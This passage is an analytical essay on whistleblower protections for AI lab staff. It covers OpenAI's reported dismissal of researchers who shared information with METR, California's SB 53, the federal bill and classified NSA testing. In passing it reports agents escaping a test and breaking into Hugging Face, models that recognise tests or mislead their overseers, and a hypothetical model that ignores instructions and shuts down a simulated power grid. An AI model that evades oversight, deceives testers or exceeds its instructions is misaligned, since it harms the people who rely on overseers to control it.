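The chats also make it unclear which outside group was at issue, because Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, but Greenblatt worked for Redwood. OpenAI had let Redwood in after the Hugging Face incident, so contact with Redwood's staff was not obviously improper, though that would depend on the chats' dates and contents. It is also unclear how OpenAI gained access to personal phones, and whether the researchers agreed.

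### What was shared, and with whom

Little public information on the central question was available in the first weeks. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could support either side. Somebody investigating how agents escaped from a test might need to know about the systems they ran on. But METR's report was about the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration", which suggests that infrastructure details may have been outside its subject.

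Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, wrote after the first reports that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on AI whistleblowers, withheld judgement because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom, though he doubted that any law protected disclosures to an outside safety group. Bullock's caution suited the evidence better. Casar had good reason to demand an explanation, but he could not yet have known whether the information concerned a danger.

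On 29 October, four weeks after the dismissals, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. According to Constantin, the lawmakers wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

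Two government investigations had already become public the week of the dismissals. California's attorney general had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. As Nolan describes them, California's investigation concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks, and neither was about the dismissals.

In their letter, the researchers did not ask for their jobs back or threaten to sue. They made three requests of OpenAI:

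- Keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and do not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR.
- Do not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring them.
- Publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

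OpenAI responded to the first request by saying it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg. On the second, it agreed that keeping advanced models monitorable required a commitment from the whole industry, including itself, which is weaker than a promise to stop if other companies do not.

The third request would probably be the most useful to an employee deciding whether to call METR. OpenAI could give its staff a written list of what they may share, with which organisations, and who has to approve it. That kind of assurance might have led the naval engineer in the earlier example to report.

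### The promise of access for outside evaluators

On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals became public, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Koch. Korbak and colleagues describe his response as a public commitment, though the words Koch quotes are less definite. About two weeks later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

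Koch says OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days later. He and his co-authors consider this a contradiction, because the company had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it.

The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of a bad motive. A company can let auditors in under contract and still forbid its staff to share material with them informally. It might become stricter about informal sharing just before giving outsiders more access. The criticism would be stronger if OpenAI had punished Korbak for giving METR information that the investigation needed. Korbak and METR should both know what information they exchanged, and METR has less to gain from the answer than Korbak or OpenAI.

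### Are their former colleagues afraid to speak?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that "internal and external communications" about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They gave no example of anyone who had kept quiet, but they could hardly have done so without exposing that person. They wrote this a week after losing their jobs, and a claim that the dismissals had harmed safety helped their own case. But they had worked closely with these people and were well placed to hear from them.

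Their explanation of the fear is convincing. They wrote that if OpenAI dismisses people for conduct that it considered normal a month earlier, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Another OpenAI researcher who also talked to METR in August would reasonably think such conversations had become riskier after seeing the company dismiss METR's official contact. This would be true even if OpenAI had strong evidence against Korbak, because the researcher would not know what it was. A specific public reason would let other staff judge whether they had done anything similar.

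The reported check of personal phones probably makes this worse. An employee who avoids company systems to talk privately with an outside expert must now consider that the company may find out about those messages too. Wang drew the broadest lesson, telling remaining staff that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups, "you could be next, without being told why". The three dismissals are weaker evidence of risk to people who only raise concerns internally, because two of the three researchers say OpenAI objected to their contact with outsiders, and Wang says it objected to her use of an executive's e-mail.

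Apart from any fear, staff may have stayed silent because they thought warnings would achieve nothing, a common worry among federal employees in the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey. The House Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, which could discourage an employee who heard about the exchange from raising another warning.

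### Who has spoken, and when

AI company staff have not gone silent, but much of the best-known criticism came before the dismissals or from people who had already left.

| Who spoke | Company | When | Named? | Still employed there when they spoke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two employees who warned executives about monitoring | OpenAI | Months before the July breach | No | Yes |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | September | Yes | Yes |
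| Daniel Selsam | OpenAI | September | Yes | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September | Yes | No, resigned |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | By early October | Yes | No, resigned |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | OpenAI | 8 October | Yes | No, dismissed |
| Sources for Axios | OpenAI and Anthropic | 24 November | No | Unclear |

Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Coxon resigned before the OpenAI dismissals, and from a different company, so the resignation is not evidence of how OpenAI's staff reacted to them.

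Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. By early October he had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. It is unclear whether he decided to leave before or after the company dismissed the three researchers.

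The departures of Coxon and Robinson show that people can criticise an AI company once they have left it. That is easier than it was before May 2024, when OpenAI's exit papers still included a promise never to disparage the company. But someone who has resigned no longer has to fear dismissal, so these two cases are weak evidence of what an employee who wants to keep their job would do.

Hubinger and Selsam are more useful for comparison because they spoke publicly under their own names while still employed. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI might destroy humanity within a decade. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) gives his estimate only as a "nonzero chance", but according to *AISN #81* he put it above 10 percent. Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models increasingly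 recognise when someone is testing them, which makes their real behaviour harder to assess. Both men spoke before the dismissals, and both discussed general risks, which they could do without revealing company secrets.

In the table, everyone who spoke after 1 October was either anonymous or no longer at the company. We would expect this if staff had become more cautious. But the table covers only a few prominent cases, and they differ in subject as well as date. People may have spoken up in September mainly because AI safety was in the news, and a fall in public statements afterwards could reflect fading interest in the subject.

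### The Axios report of 24 November

The best evidence that not everyone fell silent is an Axios report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, Axios based it on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. The interviewees described a split between researchers and executives over how fast AI should develop and whether people could keep control of it. Some believed control was possible even if AI's abilities grew sharply, while others thought the technology was close to a critical threshold and wanted to pause training new models.

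The interviewees worried most about unreleased models that the companies were using internally. These models are usually more capable than the public versions, and outsiders have less chance to examine them. Interviewees also worried that models could mislead the people overseeing tests.

OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as a violation, so for an employee, talking to a reporter about an unreleased model would be a clearer breach than most conversations with an outside safety researcher. If some of the interviewees were current OpenAI staff, they took a serious risk less than two months after the dismissals. But "people familiar with internal discussions" could include former employees, advisers and executives, and the number of interviews does not show how many people refused to talk.

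The report may even be a sign that disclosures are shifting from METR to the press. A researcher who no longer dares to write to METR under their own name might speak anonymously to a journalist instead. OpenAI would then have less control over what becomes public, and the researcher would lose the advice of somebody who could help fix the problem.

A better test of the claim would compare the same activity before and after 1 October, at OpenAI and at an AI company that had not dismissed anyone in this way. Researchers could ask staff anonymously whether they would report a dangerous finding, to whom, and what would stop them. They could also count how often staff worked with outside safety groups, which the dismissals seem most likely to have discouraged.

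According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which gives a rough baseline for how many staff were willing to put their names to a safety cause. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would be some evidence of fear, although it could also mean that fewer of them agreed with it.

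## Whom AI lab staff may lawfully tell: regulators, colleagues, outside experts and the press

The law lets AI company staff report a dangerous finding to some recipients even if their company forbids them to tell anyone. In California, home to many of the largest AI companies, the most important new protection is SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who warn their superiors, some colleagues or the government about a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. The protection does not cover giving the same warning to an outside safety group or a newspaper.

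### Who can report a danger under SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Other companies have probably qualified since then by training newer models.

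An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include an injury caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks a court could read the definition of a protected employee broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of the safety team. An employee in a borderline role may not find out whether they are protected until after they have been dismissed.

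The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do one of the following:

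- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The employee's belief about the number of deaths only has to be reasonable, but even a reasonable belief is hard to form when the technology is new. LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage reporting, and notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

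The test excludes some serious findings. To show why employees need protection when no law clearly applies, Bullock and Arnold imagined a company whose tests show that users can get a new model to plan and execute cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars and crippling critical infrastructure. However much damage the attacks did, SB 53 would probably not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because a person would be directing them.

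Child-safety concerns can also fall outside the test. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would probably not have protected her for raising the concerns unless they involved a broken law.

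### Did late amendments leave most staff out?

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it. In its findings, the legislature argued for a targeted law, describing whistleblower protections as a key way to increase transparency and saying the state should watch the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. Another argument for protecting a small group of employees is that people who handle safety incidents are likely to judge risks better than their colleagues, so the attorney general should receive better-informed reports.

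But before passing the bill, legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and limited some categories of safety incident to those that cause actual harm. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, says the law fails to protect most people who work at AI companies.

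The loss of contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to evaluate models or attack them to find faults. The claim about the majority of workers is right for dangers that break no law but too strong for other reports, because California already had a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken a local, state or federal law. The employee can tell a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

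SB 53 made the older statute more useful by creating new legal duties for AI companies, whose violations employees can report. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A recruiter or an accountant who learns that the company has ignored its own framework can therefore report it under the older statute, even though they could not report the underlying danger by itself.

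Neither law covers contractors, although LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

### Anonymous reports, gag rules and remedies

Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Employees often stay silent because they believe nothing will happen if they report, and monthly updates could help with that.

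Anonymity may be harder to guarantee. If only a few people can use the channel, managers may be able to guess who wrote a report, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying to find out. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for protection against retaliation. An employee whose fear is honest but poorly supported could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

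The law also forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A company that adopts such a clause breaks the law even if it never sues anyone. The two lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government say this stops companies from barring employees from "speaking publicly", but the text covers only reports to the recipients named in the law. A non-disparagement agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 might still comply with SB 53 if it clearly allowed those reports.

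An employee who sues must show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A rule like this could have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner challenge his dismissal if his security memo counted as a protected disclosure. A separate California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026).

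A court can order a company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to grant one, the judge must consider the "chilling effect on other covered employees", so the law treats fear among colleagues as a separate harm. An employee who wins can also recover lawyers' fees. The lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government object that SB 53 does not explicitly allow compensation for lost income or emotional distress. LawAI expects that damages would be available, and the text partly supports this by preserving remedies under other state laws.

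The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's rules on publishing and reporting safety information. Because $10,000 is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, the threat of a lawsuit deters retaliation more than the fine does.

Nobody yet knows how often employees use the law. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report will not count concerns raised only inside a company. A low number could mean that employees saw few dangers, that companies fixed them, or that employees were afraid to report them.

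### The SEC rule, trade secrets and European law

Other protections depend on what the finding reveals. SEC Rule 21F-17, which came from the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, forbids anyone to impede reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission of possible securities violations. As with SB 53, a company can break the rule by imposing a gag clause, even if nobody obeys it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, and one led to an $18 million penalty. The rule would matter for an AI safety finding mainly if the company had misled investors about that finding. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities or shareholder fraud.

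Under section 1833(b) of Title 18, which Congress added in 2016, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal, and it protects contractors as well as employees. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of a worker's confidentiality agreement cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from that worker in a trade-secret suit.

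The immunity protects an employee from liability but not from dismissal, and it does not cover disclosures to reporters or safety groups. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover an employee who tells the attorney general about a lawful danger. SB 53 protects that report, but if the company sued over the secrets in it, the employee would have to argue that the lawsuit was itself illegal retaliation.

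European law covers more people and, in some cases, public disclosure. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports that a company has broken the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects contractors, volunteers and suppliers' staff as well as employees. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). People may go to the press only as a last resort, under the conditions that OpenAI's policy lists for its European staff. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and the directive is carried out through national laws. A tester employed by OpenAI in San Francisco probably could not use the directive to challenge a dismissal there.

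### The federal bill and proposals to override state law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let somebody steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths that such a danger must threaten. A worker who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double back pay.

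The bill would protect employees who report to people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem, the US attorney general, federal regulators and law enforcement, or any member or committee of Congress. Chris Coons, one of the bill's Senate backers, said he was concerned by how much more technology companies know about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public (Senator Coons's office, 2025). Of those three groups, the bill would protect employees only for telling regulators, not independent researchers or the public.

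Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it. They object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", because a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. They also want the bill's definition of back pay to explicitly include equity. By self-reported figures, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. They propose protections for foreign staff, who can lose the right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. The bill would make gag clauses unenforceable against whistleblowers, but the group wants to ban companies from writing them at all, as the SEC rule does.

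Congress had not passed the bill by late August 2026. In June, Grassley and Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. The outlook for AI safety legislation then worsened in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By the end of that month, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

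Some of the same negotiations could remove California's protections. A House draft from June proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). President Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim in December 2025, but SB 53 still took effect the next month.

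SB 53 already does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If Congress overrode the act without passing new whistleblower protections, safety staff in California would lose their right to report a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 would probably remain in force, because it is a general employment law, but staff would have fewer violations to report if the state's AI rules disappeared.

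### One finding, five recipients

Suppose a tester on the safety team of a large AI company in San Francisco finds a prompt that gets an unreleased model to give expert-level help with making a dangerous virus. The company plans to release the model next month with a filter that she thinks will fail. She has good reason to believe that more than 50 people could die. Nothing in her finding is classified.

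| Recipient | Protected if the company has broken no law? | Protected if she reasonably believes it has? | Protected under the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, by SB 53 | Yes, by section 1102.5 and, for breaches of SB 53, by SB 53 too | Yes |
| A regulator | California's attorney general or a federal authority: yes. Other state agencies: no | Yes, any government agency | Federal regulators: yes. State regulators: apparently not |
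| A member of Congress | Unclear | Likely for evidence to an official inquiry, less clear for a private letter | Yes |
| A third-party evaluator | No | No | No |
| A journalist | No | No | No |

Her manager is the simplest person to tell and may be able to delay the release. If the manager does nothing, she can go to the attorney general without asking permission or waiting for an internal investigation to finish. A colleague on the marketing team who overheard the same finding would have no such right unless the company had broken a law, for example by making a misleading public claim that the filter worked.

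Telling a regulator might still achieve little. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering the risk to trade secrets and national security.

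It is unclear whether SB 53 protects staff who report to Congress, because the law covers reports to "a federal authority" without defining the term. LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. OpenAI's policy allows its staff to contact them, but that is only a company's promise. The federal bill would settle the question for any AI company, though the tester would also have to show that her employer's filter was not an appropriate response.

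An employee whose job includes sending test results to an evaluator such as METR can do so within the limits the company has set. If she goes beyond them, the company can dismiss her, even if METR is the organisation most likely to understand the fault. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said they had not exceeded their mandates, but they could not point to a law that protected disclosure to the recipient.

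She can get outside advice more safely by consulting a lawyer or using Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. An expert's answer might help her decide whether her fear is reasonable, but the expert would not see the prompt or the test results.

Telling a journalist could alert the public fastest but would carry the greatest legal risk. The company could dismiss the employee and sue her for revealing its secrets. Publishing the prompt could also help somebody make the virus if the company released the model before fixing it.

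### Should the law protect reports to outside experts and the press?

Charlie Bullock of LawAI knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups. After the OpenAI dismissals, Bullock also wrote that the law probably should not protect such disclosures, according to Nolan.

Bullock did not explain his view in that comment, but his 2025 article with Arnold suggests a reason. A law that covered too many recipients might let disgruntled employees hand valuable technical secrets to competitors. Bullock and Arnold praised the federal bill for limiting the recipients of danger reports to government officials and people inside the company, though they acknowledged that this left out the media and watchdog groups. Officials can also keep a secret more reliably than reporters, whose job is to publish.

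Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, takes the opposite view with his co-authors. Gitau and colleagues argue that existing rules give employees an all-or-nothing choice: stay within official channels even when those have failed, or go public and lose all protection. They would protect disclosure to the press, researchers or the general public when the employee meets one of these conditions:

- They have already reported the problem, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
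- They reasonably believe there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- They reasonably believe that reporting it would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence.

Classified information would not qualify. The group presents the proposal as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could develop their products freely while employees could still warn the public.

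Koch's position has not been entirely consistent. In a companion guide published the same month, Ganz and Koch declined to recommend protection for public disclosure because it was "unprecedented in the US". That claim is too broad, because the Whistleblower Protection Act protected Robert MacLean, a federal employee who had told a reporter. Extending a similar right to employees of private AI companies would still be a large change.

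The third condition is the hardest to defend, because an employee could skip every official channel after deciding that none would help. The first is easier to check, and the limited powers of California's agencies make it more persuasive. If the tester reports a danger that breaks no law and the attorney general cannot act on it, the model may still go on sale even though the tester used the protected channel correctly.

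Gitau and colleagues also want to protect evaluators who discover problems themselves. An evaluator's staff usually have no employment contract with the AI company, so neither SB 53 nor the federal bill as written would clearly cover them if they reported a problem. The proposal would cover anyone a company gives access to a private AI system under a written agreement. Gitau and colleagues point to the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the public company. Their proposal would protect an evaluator who warned the government, but not the tester who told the evaluator.

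Bullock's concern about trade secrets applies much more to newspapers than to evaluators, who can agree to keep information confidential and may already have seen the model. A law could protect reports to approved evaluators without protecting leaks to the press. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law setting up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, according to Lau and colleagues. That framework could supply the list of approved evaluators. Legislators would still have to decide whether an employee may approach a certified evaluator that the company has not hired.

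## Classified tests of AI models: when the Espionage Act could reach lab staff

AI lab staff mostly handle their employers' secrets. Some may now also see US government secrets, because the National Security Agency (NSA) has a leading role in classified tests of how well advanced AI models can attack computer systems. An employee who took test results home could face the same kind of charge as Wen Ho Lee and Thomas Drake.

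### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The agencies also had to set a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are above it and so count as covered frontier models. The government can share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some lab staff may learn how a model performed.

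The order also called for a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Developers and officials choose these partners together. The partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for new models, but companies still have reasons to cooperate. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a non-profit, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order. Within 90 minutes, Anthropic had suspended worldwide access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The law firm Ropes & Gray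 also warns that a voluntary scheme can become an expected standard once many companies join.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### The government's reasons for secrecy

A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital or bank repair them, or help a criminal shut the institution down. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says Anthropic's Mythos model helped motivate the order. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that such models can find previously unknown flaws and write working attacks with little human help.

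There are good reasons to keep a test of these abilities secret. The tasks might reveal attack methods that the NSA knows about and its adversaries don't. Developers could train a model on published tasks, which would raise its score without making the score more informative, and a company that knew the threshold could aim just below it. A foreign government could also learn from the results which model was most worth stealing.

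A recent dispute over encryption illustrates the last concern. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, and this stayed secret for months. interstice (2026), who reposted the article on the forum LessWrong, highlighted its claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is true, the NSA has more influence over releases than the word "voluntary" suggests.

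Secrecy also has drawbacks. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. Protect Democracy argues that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of failure that let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. Outsiders may also have fewer official results to compare with their own, because in June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing body to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office defended the body's open publication as useful to the whole research field.

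### Is the framework still unclassified?

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official said the administration did not have to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

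The next day, officials went through the framework with companies, and some of its contents leaked almost immediately. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, which their developers do not release for anyone to run. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release it.

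Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the two sides also reached an agreement in September, but that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

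The government explained its refusal in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. It withheld all 60 pages it had found:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority;
- 46 pages of correspondence telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

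The case for withholding the correspondence is fairly strong, because a thief could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful model to decide where to steal it. The government gave a different reason, which was that the names came from confidential customer lists.

Its grounds for withholding the framework include Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers only records that are properly classified under an executive order. The government therefore appears to claim that at least part of the framework is classified, three months after an official indicated that it was not. The official may have been wrong, or somebody may have classified the document later. The 2009 order on classification allows an agency to classify a document after receiving a request for it, if a senior official directs the decision. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave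 damage" to national security, a phrase that matches neither the "serious" damage required for Secret nor the "exceptionally grave" damage required for Top Secret.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed in early November.

### Why a company's own finding is not ordinarily classifiable

The 2009 order lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it. Results from an AI company's tests of its own model on its own computers normally meet none of these conditions. The NSA cannot classify those results just because they are alarming, although it can classify its own analysis of the same model. The results could qualify for classification if the company did the tests under a government contract, or signed an agreement giving the government control over who could see them. The framework's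 confidentiality terms might include such control, but the public can't check.

Nuclear weapons information is different because Restricted Data, as defined in the Atomic Energy Act, is secret from the moment it exists, and the definition does not depend on who produced it. The government relied on this in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had no security clearance and said he had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law can cover what a private citizen works out alone.

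A model's answer to a question about nuclear weapon design could therefore be Restricted Data even if nobody in government has seen it. No equivalent rule automatically makes a model's hacking skill or its knowledge of viruses secret.

### Three documents held by one evaluator

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company asks an unreleased model to look for weaknesses in one computer on a simulated power grid. In 12 of 20 attempts, the model ignores its instructions to stop there and shuts down the whole grid. She writes a report based only on the company's own tests.

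She has a security clearance, and the NSA later tells her the model's score on its classified benchmark. She adds the score to a second copy of the report. She also has a government guide to the 30-day review. The guide is marked "CUI", for Controlled Unclassified Information, and includes an instruction not to release it.

| Question | Company report | Report with the NSA score | Government guide |
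|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government own or control the information? | No | It controls the score, but not the rest | Yes |
| Could it be national defense information? | Possible, but hard to prove | Very likely | Possible, but the lack of classification helps the defence |
| Could prosecutors charge her with keeping a copy at home? | Only with a weak case under section 793 | Yes | Yes, but wilfulness would be hard to prove |
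| Could they charge her with giving it to a reporter? | Only with a weak case under section 793 | Yes | Yes, with similar difficulties |

### The company report

Section 793 can apply to documents the government does not own, so the limits on classification do not completely protect the evaluator. A finding that a model can shut down a power grid could fall within the broad meaning of national defense that the Supreme Court accepted in *Gorin*. But prosecutors would struggle to show that the finding was closely held. In Heine's case, the court asked whether the armed services had tried to keep the facts secret, and a company that hides a result from its competitors is not acting for the government.

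Prosecutors would also have to show that the reporter was "not entitled to receive" the report. Courts have used the classification rules to decide who is entitled to secret papers, but those rules do not cover a private company's unclassified test results.

The encryption dispute suggests how the government could build a stronger case. Officials have already asked AI companies to pause their encryption work. If officials also asked a company to keep a finding secret, and the company told its staff about the request, prosecutors could argue that the government was trying to protect the finding. The defence could answer that a request is not a law, and that officials should not be able to create a crime by making one. The defence seems to have the stronger argument where the company could lawfully have published the finding itself, but a prosecution would still be frightening for the employee.

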